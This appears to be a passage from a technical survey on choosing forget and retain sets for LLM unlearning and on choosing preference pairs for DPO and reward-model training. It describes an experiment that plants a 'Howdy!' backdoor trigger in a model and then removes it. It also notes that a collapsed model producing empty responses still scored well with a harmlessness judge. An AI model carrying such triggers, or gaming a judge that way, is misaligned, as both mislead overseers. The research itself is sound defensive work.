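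| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5 27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5 27B: neighbors kept | Gemma 4 31B: chains broken | Gemma 4 31B: neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Unlearning every supporting fact badly damaged nearby knowledge, especially in Gemma. Unlearning only the minimum cut avoided most of that damage, but on Gemma it also left many chains at least partly intact. These scores make the method look slightly better than it is, because the test leaves the supporting facts out of the neighboring facts it checks. If a model forgets who Ginny's parents are, for example, it has lost a true and harmless fact, but the scores don't count that as damage.

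The method also worked less well for longer lists. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

### Choosing the retain set

In theory, the retain set is everything in the training data outside the forget set. Developers rarely have all of that, and they couldn't train on it again if they did, so they have to choose a sample.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines neighboring data with general text. For hazardous biology, the neighboring data are harmless academic texts and the general text is from Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues used only Wikipedia text, which may be one reason their models lost so much knowledge of college biology. *GRACE* cites a similar finding from research on making models forget individual people or subjects, in which a retain set with all kinds of neighboring examples preserved more than a retain set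 with only one kind.

Neighbors play the same role here as harmless look-alikes do in refusal training. They show the model where the boundary is between what to forget and what to retain. General text can't do this because the forget loss barely affects the model's performance on it. But neighbors may include supporting facts that let the model reconstruct a target, so a developer should check for such facts before adding neighbors to the retain set.

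### Building both sets from a few examples

Developers often start with only a handful of bad outputs and a large, mixed collection of training data, without knowing which examples to unlearn and which to retain. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation, RASLIK, in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*. It computes the gradient for the bad outputs and compares it with the gradient of every training example, using random projections to keep the computation manageable. The examples with the highest cosine similarity become the forget set, and those with the lowest become the retain set.

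In one experiment, they trained models to answer with science fiction whenever a prompt began with "Howdy!", then tried to remove this behavior. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The first two columns measure overlap with reference responses. The last column shows the average probability a classifier assigns to a response to a trigger prompt not being science fiction.

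| Selection method | Trigger prompts (lower is better) | Ordinary prompts (higher is better) | Not science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Text embeddings | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| True trigger examples, random retain set | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| RASLIK forget set, random retain set | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| RASLIK | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Random selection left the behavior in place because few of the training examples contained the trigger. Selection is clearly necessary in this case, whereas in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, every article in the pool was already relevant.

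RASLIK's retain set seems to have been important. With a random retain set instead, RASLIK's forget set removed much less of the science fiction than the true trigger examples did. On a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the retain set made no difference to how much science fiction was removed.

Liu and colleagues report that no other method beat RASLIK on both forgetting and retention in any of their eight settings. This is a lenient standard, since the same is true of random selection in this table.

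Choosing the retain set by dissimilarity also tends to fill it with material that unlearning was unlikely to damage. Harmless neighbors of the target tend to have gradients similar to the target's, so they rank low as retain examples and may even end up in the forget set.

*GRACE* addresses this by selecting each set as a whole:

1. Average the gradients of a few seed examples to get a forget direction $g_f$.
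2. Collect the training examples whose gradients are most similar to $g_f$, four times as many as the forget set needs.
3. Choose the forget set from these by orthogonal matching pursuit with non-negative weights, using $g_f$ as the target.
4. For every example outside this group, remove the part of its gradient $g$ that lies along the forget direction:
$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f .$$
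5. Sort the results into clusters, and choose ten examples from each cluster whose combined gradient approximates the cluster's average.

For instance, if the forget direction is (1, 0), a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). An example that partly resembles the target can therefore still join the retain set because of its other content. The retain set still doesn't cover the closest neighbors, because examples that reach the candidate group in step 2 but aren't chosen for the forget set are excluded from the retain set too.

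The researchers hid 100 Harry Potter passages among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones. They started from 10 and 20 seed examples. This is the share of retrieved examples that belonged to the hidden sets:

| Selection method | Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 8B | Harry Potter, Qwen2.5 3B | Biosecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | Biosecurity, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
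| Text embeddings | 48% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| RASLIK | 29% | 16% | 62% | 81% |
| GRACE | 47% | 43% | 82% | 88% |

Gradients were most useful for separating biosecurity texts from ordinary medical texts, which share vocabulary. Harry Potter passages contain distinctive names, and an embedding that needs little compute found them slightly better than gradients did.

Even the best selection methods filled about half of the Harry Potter forget set with other material, yet the models still forgot the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, forgetting averaged at least 0.95 for every unlearning method, and the choice of selection method changed it by at most 0.012. A forget set can evidently contain many mistakes and still pass this kind of test. However, an AI judge rated answers as leaking somewhat less with embedding selection than with *GRACE*.

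Selection had more effect on what the models kept. *GRACE* had the best general performance in six of eight combinations of model and unlearning method. Its largest lead was with gradient ascent and a retain loss on Llama, where it scored 0.46, compared with 0.30 for RASLIK and 0.21 for embeddings. Most of its other leads over embeddings were 0.06 or less. The comparison doesn't include a random retain set, so it doesn't show whether clustering and matching work better than random selection. Removing the clustering step changed the scores by at most 0.02.

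The researchers also swapped the sets chosen by the two gradient methods. These are the general performance scores for Llama with SimNPO, a variant of NPO:

| Forget set | Retain set | Biosecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | GRACE | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| RASLIK | GRACE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GRACE | RASLIK | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| RASLIK | RASLIK | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Replacing the retain set chosen by *GRACE* worsened results by 0.06 on both tasks, while replacing its forget set worsened them by 0.02 to 0.03. A developer with limited time should probably spend more of it choosing the retain set than the forget set, although most research on selection for unlearning has focused on the forget set.

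Both gradient methods depend on the seed examples having something in common. If half of them concern one person's medical records and half concern malware, their average gradient may point toward neither, and the method will then retrieve a poor forget set for both. The researchers recommend splitting such a request into separate ones. Each then needs its own seed examples and a check for damage to related knowledge.

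## Choosing preference pairs to label

Refusal training and unlearning both require the developer to know exactly what the model should say or forget. Comparing two responses is often easier. Someone who couldn't write a good answer to a question about self-harm may still see at once which of two answers is better. The model can write both responses, so most of the budget goes to paying people to compare them, and the developer has to decide which pairs are worth labeling.

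### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives the better one a 95% chance.

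A reward model estimates $r$ from labeled pairs. In the simplest version, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a feature vector that a language model computes from the prompt and response. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high estimated reward and penalizes it for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. In their survey, Liu and colleagues derive it from the same trade-off between reward and drift. The model $\pi$ that strikes the best balance satisfies

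$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. That last term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared, so the language model's own probabilities can serve as an implicit reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimizes

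$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

### What one comparison teaches

Let $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$ be the chance that the first one wins. Let $s$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is $s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(s-p)\,z$. The Fisher information from one comparison is therefore

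$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-p)^2\big]\, zz^\top = p(1-p)\, zz^\top .$$

A comparison is therefore more informative when its outcome is harder to predict and when the two responses differ more. The table shows the effect of predictability, with $z$ held fixed.

| Chance that the first response wins | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Labels needed to match one from an even pair | 1 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 25 |

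If one response wins 95% of the time, 19 labels out of 20 only confirm what the reward model could have predicted.

Labeling two refusals with almost the same wording provides almost no information, because $z$ is near zero even though $p$ is near 0.5. The most informative pairs contain very different responses of about equal quality, such as a blunt refusal and a careful partial answer.

The weight depends on $p$, which is unknown before labeling, so some methods leave it out and add up $zz^\top$ alone. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that such designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal. Its method keeps the weight and chooses the annotator along with the pair. If an annotator's choices follow $\sigma(b\,\theta^\top z)$, where a higher $b$ means more reliable judgments, the information becomes $b^2 p(1-p)zz^\top$. When $p = 0.5$, an annotator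 with $b = 0.5$ provides a quarter as much information as one with $b = 1$, so the better annotator is worth up to four times the pay. Reliability can also vary by subject, which matters for harms that only a specialist would recognize.

### D-optimal selection for DPO

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies D-optimal design to DPO, choosing pairs to minimize the volume of uncertainty about the parameters. It treats only the last layer of the language model as unknown, so the log-odds that one response beats another are linear in $z$, apart from a constant that depends on the reference model. Each comparison again adds a multiple of $p(1-p)zz^\top$ to the information matrix $M$, and greedy selection repeatedly takes the pair with the largest $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$.

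The method has two versions. ADPO starts with unlabeled pairs and collects labels as it goes. ADPO+ is for a pool that people have already labeled but is too large to train on, and it uses the existing labels to improve the design.

The error in the estimated log-odds shrinks at the rate $d/\sqrt{n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the prompts and responses are diverse enough. Kveton and colleagues also report good results in simulations and on language models. The theorem's guarantee is weak at small budgets. With 4,096 features and 1,000 labels, $d/\sqrt{n}$ is about 130, while the log-odds of a 95% preference are 2.9.

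D-optimal selection is useful for safety data because it can favor harmless requests that resemble harmful ones already in the set. Suppose the feature difference between refusing and answering is $(1, 0.2)$ for a burglar's question and $(1, -0.2)$ for a locksmith's, so that the second feature distinguishes the two kinds of request. If $M$ starts at $0.1\,I$, the weight $p(1-p)$ is left out, and the burglar's pair is added to the set, then a second copy of that pair scores 0.9 and the locksmith's pair scores 2.3. D-optimal selection therefore picks the locksmith's pair, which gradient similarity to a target set of refusals would have ranked last.

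### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, dropped the assumption that only the last layer changes. Their method works in rounds:

1. Take 1,000 random prompts and have the current model write three responses to each, which gives 3,000 possible pairs.
2. Compute the LoRA gradient of the implicit reward for each response, shorten it by random projection as LESS does, and scale the gradients to equal length.
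3. For each pair, let $v$ be the difference between the two gradients. Choose the pair with the largest $v^\top V^{-1} v$, where $V$ is the sum of $vv^\top$ over the pairs chosen so far. Update $V$ and repeat until there are 50 pairs.
4. Label the 50 pairs, train the model on them with DPO, and return to step 1.

This is greedy D-optimal selection with gradient differences as features, but without the $p(1-p)$ weight. Updating $V$ after every choice keeps near-copies out of the same batch.

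Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, using Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B. Models trained on the pairs it selected generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier active methods. In one setting this advantage disappeared by the last round, and Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to differ less on larger models and very noisy data. The same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the final responses, so the experiment measures how efficiently the method raises that model's scores, not how people would judge the responses.

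Another of their experiments gives a reason not to reuse preference pairs selected for one model to train another. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two different datasets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the best win rate of the three for one version and the worst for the other. Earlier experiments on instruction data found that examples chosen with one model often help another, but preference pairs may transfer less well.

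### When the winner is already clear

A reward model only has to rank two responses correctly, which doesn't require a precise estimate of how far apart they are. Zhao and Jun (2026) object to D- and G-optimal designs for this reason in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Both criteria are meant to shrink wide confidence intervals, G-optimality by reducing the largest prediction variance. But a wide interval does no harm if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the preferred response is then already clear.

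These four hypothetical pairs show how much the choice of rule matters. "Width" is the distance from a pair's estimated reward difference to either end of its interval.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Interval | Width | Width² × $p(1-p)$ | Width − difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 | 2.0 | 0.18 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.20 to 2.20 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.60 to 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
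| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A rule based on width alone picks pair 1, whose winner is already settled. D-optimal selection with the weight $p(1-p)$ picks pair 2, so adding the weight partly resolves the objection. A rule that chooses the smallest estimated difference picks pair 4, where the two responses are almost equally good and a mistake would matter little. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule uses the last column and picks pair 3, whose winner is least settled.

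They derive this approach from a design objective. Let $\lambda$ be the share of labels that each pair receives, $\theta^*$ the true parameters, and $H(\lambda)$ the resulting information matrix, including the weights. The best shares solve

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}}{|z^\top \theta^*|}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty that G-optimality would minimize, and the denominator is the size of the true reward difference. A pair with a difference of 3 can therefore have 30 times as much uncertainty as a pair with a difference of 0.1 and still have the same ratio. Since $\theta^*$ is unknown, the full algorithm works in rounds, and in each round it estimates the parameters, sets aside the pairs whose winner is clear, and computes a new design for the rest.

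The algorithm ranks every pair correctly with a probability that the developer chooses. The main term in the number of labels it uses is the square of the objective's minimum, times logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels for any method with the same guarantee. If no pair is more lopsided than 95% to 5%, the squared minimum is at most 2.6 times the matching quantity in that bound.

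The proof also requires a warm-up phase that makes the guarantee useless in practice for language models. With 4,096 features, the formula calls for more than 20 billion warm-up labels. The paper's simulation had 15 features and used 75. The theory contributes a better target for selection.

In one of Zhao and Jun's examples, there are $d$ pairs, each testing a separate feature, and every reward difference is 1 except for one small difference $\epsilon$. A greedy G-optimal rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels because it keeps selecting pairs whose preferred response is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

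Savings on real data were smaller. The researchers trained a linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2 2B, using Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They added labels in batches of 50 and repeated the experiment 50 times. Their greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated difference gave slow progress at first but later caught up.

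Zhao and Jun also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the greedy rule's picks higher on average, but the advantage over D-optimal selection was small, and some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the rewards in either test, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

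### A large test against random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with online DPO, in which the current model writes new responses during training. It compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an earlier method, active preference learning. This method first selects the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward.

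The second stage favors pairs that the model already ranks confidently, which the weight $p(1-p)$ would put near the bottom. Lin and colleagues tested a version of the same method and found it erratic. They suggest that labeling such pairs often exposes mistaken rankings early in training but changes little later, when most of the confident rankings are correct.

For the harmlessness setting, Oh and colleagues took 10,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset and trained three models for 625 steps. Four judges supplied the labels: Beaver, a reward model for safety; DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; and GPT-5-mini. Each judge also measured how often it preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. The last two columns show the average change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks, in percentage points. All figures are averages over three runs.

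| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Llama 3.2 3B | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Beaver | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
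| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Active selection had the higher win rate in six of the twelve rows. Random pairs won every comparison judged by GPT-5-mini. They also won when three versions of GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5 7B trained on general instructions, for instance by 54.7% to 49.0% with the full GPT-5.

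The exception is Gemma 2B. With Beaver and DeBERTa as judges, random pairs lowered its general capability by about 10 to 12 points, while active selection barely lowered it. Llama 3.2 3B shows the same pattern with DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models.

I would be inclined to trust this more if the averages didn't depend on so few runs.

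The losses of around 10 points have standard deviations of 14 to 16, which is what one collapsed run out of three would produce. On general instructions, active selection also collapsed in three of the nine combinations of model and judge, the same number as random selection. Over all the experiments, random pairs had an average loss above 9 points in six combinations and active selection in three, a difference that could easily be chance.

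The collapses also show that a judge's scores can be badly misleading. In one run, Gemma 2B's responses to a set of test prompts initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 were empty. Beaver still rated this model above the original more than 70% of the time, because an empty response is harmless. A developer who looked only at the harmlessness score would have counted the run as a success.

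Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. It gave no consistent gain here, though three extra minutes on one graphics processor would be worthwhile if they saved many human labels.

The researchers tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The method's second stage also conflicts with the theory of how much information a comparison provides. The results are therefore strong evidence against that method but much weaker evidence against D-optimal selection or Zhao and Jun's rule.

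### Pairs that are too difficult

Informative pairs may also be bad training data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of labeled pairs by splitting a dataset in half, training a model on one half with DPO, and computing its loss on the other. They did this three times and averaged the results. A high loss means that a model trained on other pairs ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. Largely the same pairs were difficult across different models and training runs.

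Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better on general requests when the researchers left out the hardest 40% or 50% of the pairs. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. Their method, Selective DPO, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary DPO.

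Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In tests with Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so they concluded that mislabeling wasn't the main cause.

Label noise could still explain a good part of the result, because that test can rule out only the simplest kind of mislabeling. If 30% of the hardest pairs have wrong labels, reversing every label makes 70% wrong. If the two responses in many pairs are about equally good, neither label is right and reversing it changes nothing. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, a dataset with known labeling errors, than on a smaller and cleaner one.

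Selective DPO doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because it can measure difficulty only after someone has labeled the whole pool. It also takes six training runs on half the data, as much computation as three full runs. Developers can use it to clean preference data they already have.

### Prompts with varied responses

A developer can also choose prompts before choosing pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, score each prompt by sampling several responses and using a reward model to estimate the chance $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. These chances average one half, because every pair appears in both orders, so their variance is

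$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_{ij} - \tfrac12\big)^2\Big],$$

which can be at most 0.25. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because all the answers are much alike. "How to hack a computer?" has a high one if the model sometimes refuses and sometimes gives instructions.

The researchers prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, computed with the model's implicit rewards. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore halves the limit. The result is only an upper limit, and it is hard to apply at the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference model. All implicit rewards and variances are then zero, but training on real preference labels still changes the model. A second version of the theorem uses the separate reward model and adds several error terms.

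The experiments are more useful. Guo and colleagues trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest. For each prompt, the reward model's favorite response served as the preferred one and its least favorite as the other. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length:

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
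|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High-variance prompts beat random ones in all four rows, by 0.2 to 3.4 points, and also on a second benchmark. With UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set. Guo and colleagues didn't train on a random 10%, so some of that gain may come from using a smaller set.

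### Noise, reward models and trained models

These results seem to contradict the theory, because the prompts that worked best for Guo and colleagues are the ones whose pairs have the lowest average weight in the information matrix. The average weight of a prompt's pairs is $\tfrac14 - \mathrm{PVar}(x)$, since $p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - (p-\tfrac12)^2$.

The explanation is that a label can serve two purposes. For a reward model, its value lies in reducing uncertainty about what people prefer. For the language model, its value lies in changing what the model writes. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the first response, while the model being trained implies a probability $p$. The gradient of a single label is $(s-p)z$, so its average is $(q-p)z$, and its random variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ times $z$. At the start of DPO, $p$ is 0.5 for every pair:

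| Share who prefer the first response | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average push from one label | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Random variation | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

When one response in a pair is clearly better, labeling the pair pushes the language model strongly and almost always in the right direction, whereas a label on an evenly matched pair pushes it in a random direction. Evenly matched pairs are still worth labeling for a reward model, which can learn from many such labels that two very different responses are equally good.

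Label noise and difficulty, as Gao and colleagues measure it, are both distinct from how evenly matched a pair is. An evenly matched pair has a loss of 0.69 whichever way it is labeled, while a label that contradicts a 95% prediction has a loss of 3.0. The hardest pairs in their ranking are mostly those whose labels contradict a confident model, either because the annotator made a mistake or because the pair is an exception the model hasn't learned. In safety data, such an exception could be a well-disguised harmful request for which the annotator rightly preferred a refusal. Leaving out the hardest half would remove it, so someone should read those pairs before dropping them.

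The method should then depend on what the labels are for. A developer building a reward model should prefer pairs whose winner is uncertain, as Zhao and Jun do, and should ask more than one annotator about close calls. A developer training the language model directly should look for prompts that sometimes get a safe response and sometimes a harmful one, then pair one of each. The set also needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a helpful answer preferred to a needless refusal, especially because none of these experiments measured over-refusal.

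Selecting by preference variance finds such mixed prompts but misses the worst ones, which the model always answers harmfully. If a share $h$ of the responses to a prompt are harmful, and the reward model always prefers a safe response to a harmful one and rates two of the same kind equally, the variance is $h(1-h)/2$. This is highest when half the responses are harmful and zero when all of them are. When all are harmful, the model's own responses can't form a useful pair, so someone has to write a safe response.
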